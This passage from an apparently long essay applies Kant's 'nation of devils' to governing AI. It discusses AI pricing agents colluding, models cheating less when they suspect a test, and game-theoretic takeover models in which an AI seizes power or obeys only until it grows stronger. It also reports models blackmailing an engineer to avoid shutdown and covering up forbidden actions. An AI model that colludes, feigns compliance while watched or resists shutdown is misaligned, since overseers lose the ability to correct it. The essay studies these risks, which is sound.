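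The improvement hasn't been steady, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, reports slightly more misconduct overall than in Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

All these figures are harder to interpret because the models may suspect they are being tested. Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that they treat a situation as a test and let this affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

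In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models in one environment with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

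Kant's devil would behave as Fable 5.2 did here, since he keeps the rule when he thinks someone is watching. But the added line could also have reduced cheating by making clear that the shortcut was unwelcome, as Kouremetis's instructions did. Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the line, so it probably did improve, though by less than its best test results suggest.

### Cooperation at the customers' expense

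Agents spoil cooperation when they break rules or use loopholes, but when they collude they cooperate very well, at other people's expense. Suppose two sellers buy umbrellas for £1 each, and 100 customers a day will each pay up to £2 for one. Customers all buy from the cheaper seller, or half buy from each if the prices are equal. If the sellers compete, they undercut each other until the price is close to £1 and they earn almost nothing. If they collude and both charge £2, each earns £50 a day and the customers pay about £100 more in total.

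A seller who drops his price to £1.90 gets all 100 customers and earns £90, a gain of £40. If his rival then sells at cost for ever, he loses £50 on every later day. In this repeated prisoner's dilemma, keeping the price high is worthwhile if the chance of another day is at least 0.44, and the sellers never have to speak to each other to do it. With five sellers, each would earn only £20 a day from the high price and could gain £70 by undercutting, so the chance of another day would have to be at least 0.78.

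In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran simulated markets of this kind, in which the cheaper of two sellers takes every customer. They began with seven ordinary learning algorithms, which adjust prices according to past results. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings among six of the algorithms had ended near the competitive price. Two copies of the seventh, however, kept the price 93% of the way from cost to the maximum, so sellers evidently don't need much intelligence to keep prices high.

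The prices that the language models chose depended on how Bichler and colleagues set up the models. Some models chose a price every round after seeing the full record, including the rival's prices. Two sellers of this kind could keep prices well above the competitive level. Other models saw only a summary of past results and chose a set of prices, each with a probability, for the next 25 rounds. When two of these competed, prices fell towards the competitive level, although the prompt was neutral about coordinating. In some mixed markets, one seller held a high price while the other took the customers by staying a little below it, and both prices could stay above cost. The high-priced seller occasionally cut its price to win some customers back.

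*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two identical, patient agents sustained high prices. Differences between agents weakened this collusion, but a difference in model size alone did not. A gap in capability sometimes even helped, because the larger model could set the high price and the smaller one follow it. In the mixed groups at Warwick, the less able players also seemed to learn cooperation from the more able ones, but that cooperation benefited all the players, whereas the pricing agents colluded at the expense of customers who had no part in the arrangement.

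Most of this research builds on a 2024 experiment by Sara Fish and colleagues. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), its GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds, with an instruction to maximise long-run profit and a memory of recent rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that the agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and that small changes in the wording of the prompt could change those prices substantially. The agents also wrote about rewarding and punishing the rival, but this doesn't prove that such reasoning set the prices.

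Collusion is the hard case for Kant. His constitution relies on selfish inclinations to block one another, as when two competing shopkeepers' greed limits what each can charge. But this works only while the shopkeepers don't see, or can't act on, their common interest in ending the competition. Foresight and patience help devils keep agreements, including agreements to fix prices.

The umbrella sellers also pass Kant's test of public conduct, and neither is secretly breaking a law that he wants the other to obey. Even under the universal principle of right, there may be little objection to their conduct, since a customer who dislikes the price is free not to buy.

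A legislature could forbid agreements to fix prices, but these sellers have made none that a court could find. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its meaning in competition law. Publicity helps against secret cheating, but it can make matters worse here because sellers who see each other's prices find it easier to keep them high. Hiding the prices would also make it harder for customers to compare them.

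The experiments also suggest regulating how sellers set up their pricing agents. Bichler and colleagues advise competition authorities to examine these set-ups as well as the prompts and the models. A selfish seller would choose whichever set-up earned him most, so somebody would have to inspect it, and in a nation of devils the inspector might accept a share of the £100 as a bribe.

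## Could law bind AI systems far more capable than people?

A seller who fixes prices still has to fear the inspector or bribe him, but an AI system far more capable than any person might not need to do either. It would be closer to a devil that Kant's formula seems to leave out, one so much more capable than the others that it makes sense for him to try to rule them. Law may still be people's best protection against such a system, but it could also fail when they most need it.

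### A country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should care more about whether future robots obey the law than about whether they have the right values. He compares choosing robots to choosing a country to retire in. A pensioner has few skills to sell, so she looks for low prices, people she likes and protection from theft. She doesn't choose a country by how its inhabitants answer surveys about values.

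Hanson concludes that people should want robots to be law-abiding and as capable as possible, since capable neighbours make better trading partners. If robots later became vastly more capable than humans, people could live comfortably on what they owned, provided the robots respected their property. He hopes that robots will need law to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same law will cover people.

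In Kant's terms, Hanson asks the robots only for legality, meaning that they obey the law whatever their motives. But Kant's devils all need the law for their own preservation, and each can endanger the rest. The pensioner depends on neighbours who could manage without her. In a real country she is safe partly because most of them wouldn't want to rob an old woman, and Hanson can't assume that robots would feel the same.

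Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, gives a practical reason to rely on rules. Companies can already do things that no single person could, and people control them mainly by law. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gave its staff their toilet breaks, but could hardly tell whether its policy on breaks was best by everybody's values. An AI's values would be even harder to check, at least for anyone who hadn't built it. Grace accepts, though, that if a single AI took control of everything almost at once, its values would matter most.

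### Why the strong might protect the weak

Grace at first doubted that law could protect people from much stronger machines, because it seemed that a machine should take a person's property whenever it could use it better and the gain was worth the trouble. She came to think that this reasoning considers only one machine and one person, while law works among many of each.

Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms. Law stops this if the members of a very large group commit in advance to side with whoever is attacked. A strong agent that robs a weak one then faces the whole group, so the victim's strength hardly matters. This is how a frail man of ninety can own a house even though many people in his city are strong enough to throw him out.

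The strong could still agree among themselves to abandon the weak, but Grace thinks this would be hard to organise. Plotters have to win over agents who hold most of the group's power before anyone reports them, and everyone they approach risks punishment for keeping quiet. If each agent they approach has a 1% chance of reporting them, plotters who need three allies escape detection 97% of the time. Those who need 100 escape 37% of the time, and those who need 1,000 almost never do.

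A successful plot also sets a precedent, because the winners learn that a majority can rob a minority, and any of them might be in the next minority. Suppose a looter gains 10 today but faces a one-in-five chance of losing 100 later. His expected loss is 20, twice his gain, so a devil with foresight would leave the weak alone. Intelligence helps here because a more short-sighted devil would count only the 10.

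This argument doesn't depend on kindness, so it could apply to machines. But Grace makes two exceptions. The first is an agent stronger than all the others combined, which needs no allies and can't be restrained by law. The second is an obvious dividing line between humans and machines. Machines could then guess which side the others would take without having to plot, and similar values across AI systems would make this easier. Robbing the humans would also set less of a precedent, because there might be no equally obvious next victim. If the looter's chance of being next falls from one in five to one in twenty, his average loss is only 5 and he comes out ahead.

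Grace therefore thinks people would be safer among many different kinds of machines, including mixtures of human and machine, with trade and friendships between humans and machines. She thinks it would be terrible to give the two groups separate laws from the start.

Grace's argument is good, but it relies on a narrow definition of law. She counts only law that stops agents from dominating one another, so a statute allowing people to steal from a minority would itself break the law. Yet majorities have often dispossessed minorities openly, by statute, with the support of courts and police. Grace thinks that hated minorities usually fare much better with law than without it, but she says she hasn't looked into it extensively.

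An agent may also not need to be stronger than everyone else combined. *Precedents for the unprecedented* gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who defeated the Aztec Empire with a small expeditionary force through good timing, terror and alliances with discontented subject peoples. Grace could reply that Cortés still had to assemble a powerful coalition, since his allies supplied most of the strength. But he did so in about two years, and its members had not managed to form it without him. A far more capable AI might be even better at building coalitions, in which case the difficulty of organising a plot would protect people less as AI improved.

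### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law makes conflict likely. They consider AI systems that can plan, whose goals differ from their owners', and whose ability is roughly human, though possibly well above or below it. Under that law, such a system is its owner's property. The owner has reason to shut it down or retrain it, because a better-behaved replacement is worth more, and the system has reason to prevent this.

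They model the situation as a game between people and an AI. Each can attack the other, which for people includes shutting the AI down, or leave it alone:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better in peace.

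Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to attack each other wouldn't work either, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Granting the AI a right not to be shut down wouldn't be enough, because people would gain by withdrawing it later and the AI would know that.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights that companies already have, to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the agreement like any other. In their model, each trade brings each side 3 points, and trading continues until somebody attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have got from a successful attack.

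Kant also hoped that trade would discourage war, and some evidence supports this among people. In one randomised trial that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

The model leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were necessary, but this is wrong if a player values each trade by a fixed proportion less than the one before. The total value of all future trades then has an upper limit, however many there are. For the limit to reach 5,000, each trade has to be worth at least 99.94% as much as the previous one. A player who traded every day would only need to value next year's trades at about 80% of this year's, but a player who traded once a year would need almost perfect patience. So the argument is much stronger if people and AI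 systems trade constantly.

Trust is also a problem, because attacking is the best reply to an attack. If all future trade is worth 10,000 points, a player should keep the peace if he thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will. If it is worth 5,001, he has to be 99.9% sure. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would also help with this, by showing the AI that people intend to trade.

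People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing so would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI that was better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers, if it had more valuable uses for its own computing time.

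In principle this could continue however capable the AI became. But it fails if people use up the resource that the AI is short of. People can live without computer chips but not without energy, so if energy were the scarce resource, the AI would do best to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

An AI with property might also buy more computers until it no longer needed anyone. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give it rights only on the condition that it not use its wealth to become more dangerous. They would also deny it the right to improve itself, copy itself without oversight or hide its capabilities. They write "We are dead either way" of a system that could easily defeat people and had nothing to gain from them, and they don't claim that any of these limits would restrain it.

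### Are AI systems like states?

People have some experience of living under powers much greater than themselves. *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (Elsner, 2025) compares AI systems made up of many agents to states, which also combine different intelligences to achieve what no individual could. Elsner uses checks and balances and the philosopher Hannah Arendt's concept of legitimacy to explain how the preferences of a state's constituents limit what it does. For example, a general who orders his soldiers to fire on a crowd needs them to obey.

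The comparison with states makes it harder to claim that nothing stronger than a person can be governed. But a state's soldiers and clerks are human, while an AI system would be made up mostly of other AI agents. Those agents might restrain the system for their own benefit and do nothing for people outside it, much as the citizens of a republic can restrain their government at home and let it plunder a colony.

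*The state as a model for AI control and alignment* also points out that computing could reduce the number of people involved in a state's decisions. A ruler who can replace soldiers with machines no longer has to worry that the soldiers will refuse to fire. AI could therefore weaken the restraints on existing states before anyone has found a way to apply them to AI.

### When does obedience stop paying?

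Hobbes's reply to the Foole depends on people being roughly equal in their power to kill one another. Freestone's *The perennial alignment problem* describes the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's evidence for a similar equality in early human groups, where coalitions of weaker men murdered tyrants in their sleep. Language let them conspire, and weapons made the killing easy.

An AI system doesn't sleep, may have copies in other countries, and might read the conspirators' messages. People's main advantage is that, for now, they control the chips and electricity it runs on. Freestone also mentions Aristotle's observation that the ordinary men who rowed the navy's warships had become indispensable. Weak people can have power because they can kill or because others need them, but AI could remove the second source of power too by doing their work.

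Strict equality isn't necessary for law to work, however. Suppose that an agent can either live under the law or try to seize everything, and that a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. If it cares only about its average result, it will comply as long as:

value of life under law > chance of successful seizure × value of the prize

If life under law is worth 60 to the agent and the prize is worth 100, the agent will comply until its chance of success passes 60%. If life under law is worth 90, the threshold rises to 90%. The agent could therefore prefer the law even when it is much more likely to win than to lose.

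Greater capability can change every number in this calculation. A more capable agent can earn more by lawful trade, which raises the threshold, but it is also more likely to succeed if it rebels, and it may be able to do more with the prize. The table gives some invented examples:

| Life under law | Prize | Threshold | Chance of success | Does the agent comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 60% | 10% | Yes |
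| 90 | 100 | 90% | 70% | Yes |
| 90 | 100 | 90% | 95% | No |
| 120 | 200 | 60% | 70% | No |
| 110 | 100 | None | Any | Yes |

In the fourth case, the agent gains twice as much from law as in the first, but the prize has doubled too, so the threshold is still 60%. In the last case, people add so much to the agent's life that it would be worse off having everything without them. Salib and Goldstein hope for something like this. An agent that is certain to win will seize the prize if it is worth even slightly more than life under law.

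The threshold also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If a surviving copy of the AI could still get 20, the threshold in the first case would fall from 60% to 50%. If the AI expected its owner to replace it soon, so that life under law was worth only 10, it would rebel at any chance of success above 10%. This is a strong argument for giving AI systems something to lose. People could also make the prize smaller. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would destroy valuable resources after a takeover. Cutting the prize from 100 to 70 this way would raise the threshold from 60% to about 86%, but people would have to live with the risk of the system going off by mistake.

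The law might also survive by giving the stronger side more. In another example from Salib and Goldstein, a war between people and AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is worth 40% to each, so both prefer a peaceful settlement that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, war is worth 72% to the AI and 8% to people. A settlement could still leave both better off than war, but a law that gave each side half would no longer satisfy the AI once its chance of winning passed 62.5%. This kind of peace would be a bargain that depended on the balance of power, whereas Kant wanted a law under which everyone was equal.

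An agent that expects to become stronger also has good reason to obey for now. Suppose an AI values life under law at 60 and a successful rebellion at 100, and its chance of success is 50% today but will be 95% in five years. It would comply today, and its record would look the same as that of an agent that would never rebel. People who foresaw this might want to shut it down early, and the AI would have to take that into account. Kant saw the same problem when small states threaten to attack a growing power before it harms them.

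### Limits that a capable agent may remove

The agent's chance of success depends on obstacles people have put in its way. Some of these work only because nobody has been clever enough to get past them.

Cryptography, the mathematics used to protect data and prove who sent it, is a good example. A bank can accept a payment order because it carries a digital signature that only someone with the account holder's secret key should be able to produce. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. In principle, someone could work out the secret key from the public one, but the calculation should take far too long to be practical. An agent that found a faster method could forge the order.

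In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company's researchers had independently found flaws in some of the cryptography that internet users rely on. The flaws are mathematical, so they had been there from the start. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published that July, had reported attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES, among other results, but neither attack affected systems in use.

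Anthropic says that the weaknesses found in December are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, thinks the statement strongly suggests that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent.

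The models found the weaknesses while researchers were looking for such problems, and no AI used them to escape anyone's control. The companies can now fix their systems before an attacker finds the same flaws. A supporter of law could fairly say that the models' capability helped the enforcers here.

But people had relied on this protection for years without knowing about the flaw, and it took a more capable system to find it. Nobody can list the other obstacles that a still more capable system might remove. Enforcement against a superhuman AI would depend on many of these obstacles, since people would need to know which system had acted, freeze its accounts and cut off its computers.

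A single discovery could also defeat several of these safeguards at once. In the example of the three officials, order depended on an honest bank that none of them controlled. A modern bank, the court that orders it to pay and the police who collect the evidence may all use the same cryptography. They are independent checks against an ordinary thief, but an agent that could forge digital signatures might get past all of them.

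People could use other AI systems to look for flaws in the law and enforce it. This would help as long as the enforcers stayed honest and kept up with the systems they were watching. But the enforcers might be the only ones who could tell whether the law was working, and people would have to trust them not to collude with those systems.

### Restraint without a court

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI that cares nothing for people but wants the zinc they own to make paper clips. As long as people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by letting it pass, the AI is better off buying the zinc. Thompson then argues that even an AI too strong to punish might not take everything.

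If several equally strong AI systems control different areas, people can move between them, so each system has a reason to take less so that people stay and keep producing. If a single AI controls everything, it may tax people instead of robbing them, since people who lose all they have produce little afterwards. Suppose robbery brings the AI 100 this year and 20 in every later year, while a tax brings it 60 every year. It should choose the tax if it values next year at least half as much as this one. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be that patient.

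Even an AI that had only one chance to rob people might not get much, because people could produce just enough to live on, so that it had to pay in advance for anything more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is short-sighted.

This is the best reply to anyone who thinks that unequal power must end in disaster, but it assumes that the AI would lose something by getting rid of people. If the AI could clear the land and run the mines itself, robbery might bring it 80 in each later year instead of 20. That is more than the tax, so the AI would rob people however patient it was. Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, relies on comparative advantage to keep people useful, and both arguments are weaker if people and machines need the same energy or land. An AI strong enough to take everything could probably also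 force people to produce more than they needed to live on. Thompson considers slavery and replies that a patient owner would keep its slaves healthy and educated if that made them more productive.

An AI that taxed people in this way would be a master with no law above it, much like Erhard's despotic devil. Thompson suggests that it might limit its own power with a fixed tax schedule or fair procedures, because people would then produce more. Human rulers have sometimes done this. But nobody could stop the AI from abolishing those limits once they no longer benefited it, so people would depend on its interests rather than on the law. The strongest states in Kant's league of states are in a similar position to the AI.

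People might also lose control without any rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, including through voting and consumer choice. Legislators might come to rely on AI systems to draft their bills and on AI-run companies for most of their tax revenue. Every AI system could obey the law throughout, and none would have to weigh its chances of seizing power. Hanson's pensioner would still own her savings but have little say in the laws that protected them.

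## Must AI systems value the law for its own sake?

Kant treated his devils' selfishness as fixed, so a constitution could change only how the devils acted on it. AI developers can try to shape a system's motives, because they train it before anyone has to govern it. If they could do this reliably, people would have some protection even against an AI so powerful that it would gain by breaking the law.

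Salib and Goldstein would use property and trade to make lawful conduct profitable for AI systems, without trying to change the systems' motives. This approach fails once an AI can get more by force. The alternative is to train AI systems to treat the law as binding, so that they obey it even when nobody is watching and when they would gain by breaking it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, suggest that property rights might be a substitute if developers don't achieve this in time.

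An AI of this kind would need a motive to obey the law that doesn't depend on the chance of getting caught, but it wouldn't need a good will in Kant's sense.

### Henchmen and law-followers

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to do anything illegal for them. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this serves the user. A henchman still obeys the law when breaking it would hurt the user's interests, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police.

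In 1897, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who looks at the law only to predict what will happen to him if he breaks it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a different attitude, the "internal point of view", in which a person accepts a rule as a guide to his own conduct and a standard for judging other people's. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers can design an AI to act like someone with Hart's attitude, whether or not it has a mind that could hold it.

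Kant's devil is a bad man in Holmes's sense, but a henchman may be even harder to govern, because it has nothing of its own to lose. Prison doesn't frighten it, and it won't betray its user for a lighter sentence. In the example of the three officials, a £50 reward persuaded a selfish auditor to report the treasurer, but it wouldn't persuade an auditor who was the treasurer's henchman.

When an AI does an official's job, there can also be nobody to penalize. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. Even if the American state that runs the prison is immune from lawsuits, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an AI ran the prison and forged the note, he could sue nobody, because the AI isn't a legal person, the medical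 staff were deceived, and the state is still immune. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want proof that an AI follows the law before a government gives it a job like this.

An AI that values obeying the law for its own sake would still rebel for a large enough gain if it treats breaking the law as a fixed loss to be weighed against other values. Suppose it values life under law at 60, seizing everything at 100, and a failed rebellion at 0, and it dislikes breaking the law as much as losing 40. With a 95% chance of success, rebellion is worth 95 on average, or 55 after subtracting the dislike, so the AI obeys. If seizing everything were worth 200, rebellion would be worth 150 after the same subtraction, and the AI would rebel.

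O'Keefe and colleagues describe obedience to the law as a side constraint, a limit on how the AI may pursue its user's goals. A true constraint holds no matter how much the AI could gain by breaking it. But much of what a business does has some small chance of being illegal, and an AI that refused every such risk would be useless. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the AI should perhaps take some legal risk. Someone other than the AI should decide how much, because the AI might accept more risk when the potential gain was larger.

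### Whose law, and who interprets it?

Strictly speaking, an AI currently has no law to follow, because legal duties fall on persons. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025) compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling cows to follow it. *Law-Following AI* proposes giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado 2025) calls the proposal's central innovation. Some people at the 2025 workshop worried that this would draw attention away from the developers. Others doubted that duties could work without any rights, because a court that tried an AI fairly might have to allow it a lawyer and an appeal.

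The duties would not cover every law. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules on compensating people for harm, and much less about jaywalking. They write about the United States and defend the law's authority by appealing to how a republic makes it. The proposal could do harm elsewhere. An AI that rigorously followed a despot's laws would be obedient without being just, like the devil who informs on his neighbours. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that a would-be dictator could replace reluctant soldiers and officials with AI henchmen, but one who already controlled the legislature could manage with law-following AIs.

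Unclear law is a problem even in a good republic. An AI that relied on its own reading of the law might act on conclusions no lawyer would accept. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but some rules that bind a government rarely come before a court. The prediction would also have to ignore some things that affect verdicts, because an AI that expected to hide the evidence or bribe the judge could correctly predict an acquittal for illegal conduct.

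Developers would also have to decide whether an AI should follow a law's wording or its purpose. An AI that gives away one gold ring when someone asks for "some" has followed the wording of the request. An AI that treated statutes this way would obey all of them but defeat the purpose of many. But an AI that relied on purposes could more easily read into a law whatever purpose suited it.

One judge's ruling might change the conduct of every AI in the country at once, whereas a human official who misreads a statute affects only his own cases. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest leaving such rulings to a panel of judges drawn at random. The workshop's participants also discussed how people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Legislators may have written some rules assuming that most offences would go unpunished.

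O'Keefe and colleagues think that some disobedience to unjust laws is probably necessary for a legal system to develop, and they leave open when an AI should be capable of it. Kant's "freedom of the pen" suggests a more cautious answer, in which the AI objects openly and leaves the decision to people. This would be safer than letting a very capable AI decide which laws to obey, though it would do little for people whose government ignores objections.

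### One value among others

A commenter on Hanson's essay about law-abiding robots objected that if people can build robots to value obedience to the law, they can give them other values too. Obeying the law for its own sake is a value, and developers would have to instil it by the same uncertain methods as any other. It is unclear why developers should stop at the law if those methods work, and the AI won't value the law if they fail.

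A reader of O'Keefe's earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, argued similarly that if a law is a good idea in all circumstances, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. But this depends on whose preferences the AI follows. An AI that did whatever its user wanted would help him rob his neighbour, whom the law against theft protects. O'Keefe also replied that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it. That is surely true, but it doesn't show that they would prefer law-abiding agents to kind ones.

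The better replies concern which values to choose. People disagree about ethics, and a company that trains its own moral views into an AI imposes them on everyone who uses it. O'Keefe and colleagues recall the 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini, which produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 after Google had tried to make its images more diverse. A legislature has a better claim than a company to settle such questions for everyone. This is a strong reason to start with the law, at least where people can vote out the legislature, but a weaker reason to rely on it alone, since conduct like that of the umbrella sellers may be legal. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that law should be the only constraint.

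O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is clearer than ethics because it comes from recognised sources, such as constitutions, statutes and court decisions, and courts can settle disputes about it. But many laws require "reasonable" care, and nobody can apply that word without some sense of what people expect of one another. Language models seem to have this sense. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, one comparison found that models judging whether someone had been negligent gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost, as human jurors did. But an AI can know what people consider reasonable without caring about it, so a law-following AI might need to understand human values fairly well but not share all of them.

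Grace's point that rules are easier to check than values also counts in favour of law. But we can't tell from a good record whether an AI values the law or is waiting until it is strong enough to rebel, and it is as hard to tell whether an AI values obedience as whether it values kindness.

Law has another advantage that the commenter overlooks. Most criminal laws forbid things, so an AI in doubt can usually comply by doing nothing. An AI trying to make people happy can't fall back on inaction in the same way, and a small mistake about happiness could affect everything it does.

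But an AI that valued only obedience to the law would have no reason not to change the law. Persuading legislators is usually legal, so a very capable AI might persuade them to legalise whatever it wanted to do. To prevent this, developers would have to give it some respect for people's ability to govern themselves. The commenter is therefore right that obedience protects people only if the AI has at least one other value.

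### Does good training carry over?

Developers can't train an AI on every situation it will meet, so its good conduct has to carry over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, in fictional situations where it could do something plainly wrong to reach a goal. In one, it could blackmail an engineer over an affair to avoid being shut down. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

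They then trained copies of the model further and measured how often each misbehaved. The amounts of text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of refusing in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
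| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In every example in the second row, an AI resisted a temptation very like the ones in the test, yet training on these examples achieved little. Examples that explained the refusal worked far better. The advice worked best for its size, even though the person in those conversations faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misbehaviour was 19%.

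The model that had learned from the advice also did best on a broader test of misconduct, where training on situations close to the original test hardly helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which lacked that training. A law-following AI could fail in the same way if developers taught it a list of offences and tested it on the same list.

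In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results give some support to the commenter on Hanson's essay. If explaining why an action is wrong works better than showing obedience, developers may have to teach an AI what the law is for, and so some of the values behind it. But the instructions that produced the best examples of refusal were close to an instruction to follow the law. They told the model to act openly within society's rules, to argue loudly against any rule that seemed unjust (similar to Kant's "freedom of the pen"), and to leave the final decision to humans.

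Good conduct in training also doesn't show what motive an AI has learned. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave each of two models documents describing a different set of intended values, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models ended up with different values. Similarly, the fair price Kant's shopkeeper charges doesn't reveal his motive.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, took a gloomier view in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He judges that alignment training, which aims to make an AI behave as its developers intend, often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can do more of their thinking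 without writing it down, which makes such conduct harder to catch.

The two accounts are compatible, because Lindsey is describing how the training often turns out, while Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carry over better than the obvious one. Their experiments used mostly smaller and older models, and they don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. A 1% error rate would also matter more in an AI strong enough to escape punishment than in a test, because people can correct an AI that attempts blackmail once in a hundred trials but might be unable to correct one that seizes power.

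### How much can institutions make up for?

Training doesn't have to be perfect if institutions can catch its failures. A selfish AI can be a safe bookkeeper when others can see the books, theft would gain it only a modest amount, and someone can take back more than it stole. People already rely on human bookkeepers this way without knowing much about their characters.

Institutions are much less effective when the only witnesses are other AI systems. If training works, developers could supply the honest guardians that a nation of devils lacks, but guardians copied from one model would probably share whatever flaw its training left. If each of three AI auditors has an 80% chance of being honest when unwatched, the chance that all three are corrupt is only 0.8% when their failings are independent, but could be as high as 20% when they are copies of one model. A state that wanted to rely on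 AI guardians would do better to have several developers train them separately and to keep some human guardians.

People also have to choose law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a market for AI that obeys illegal orders, because an AI that refuses them is less useful to anyone who wants to give them. Each of Kant's devils would want everyone else's AI to follow the law but would secretly exempt his own. Getting them all to use law-following AI is therefore another social dilemma that needs enforcement like the others. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest testing agents before deployment, building chips that run only certified agents, and having government agents refuse to deal with uncertified ones.

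These measures could work on selfish companies if the inspectors were honest and the government submitted its own AI to the same tests. Penalties can't guarantee that the government would do so, because it controls them. Voters and courts can pressure it, but an official with secret access to an AI that obeyed only him might soon have little to fear from either. He would have to give up that advantage voluntarily, and Kant expected similar restraint from his moral politician.
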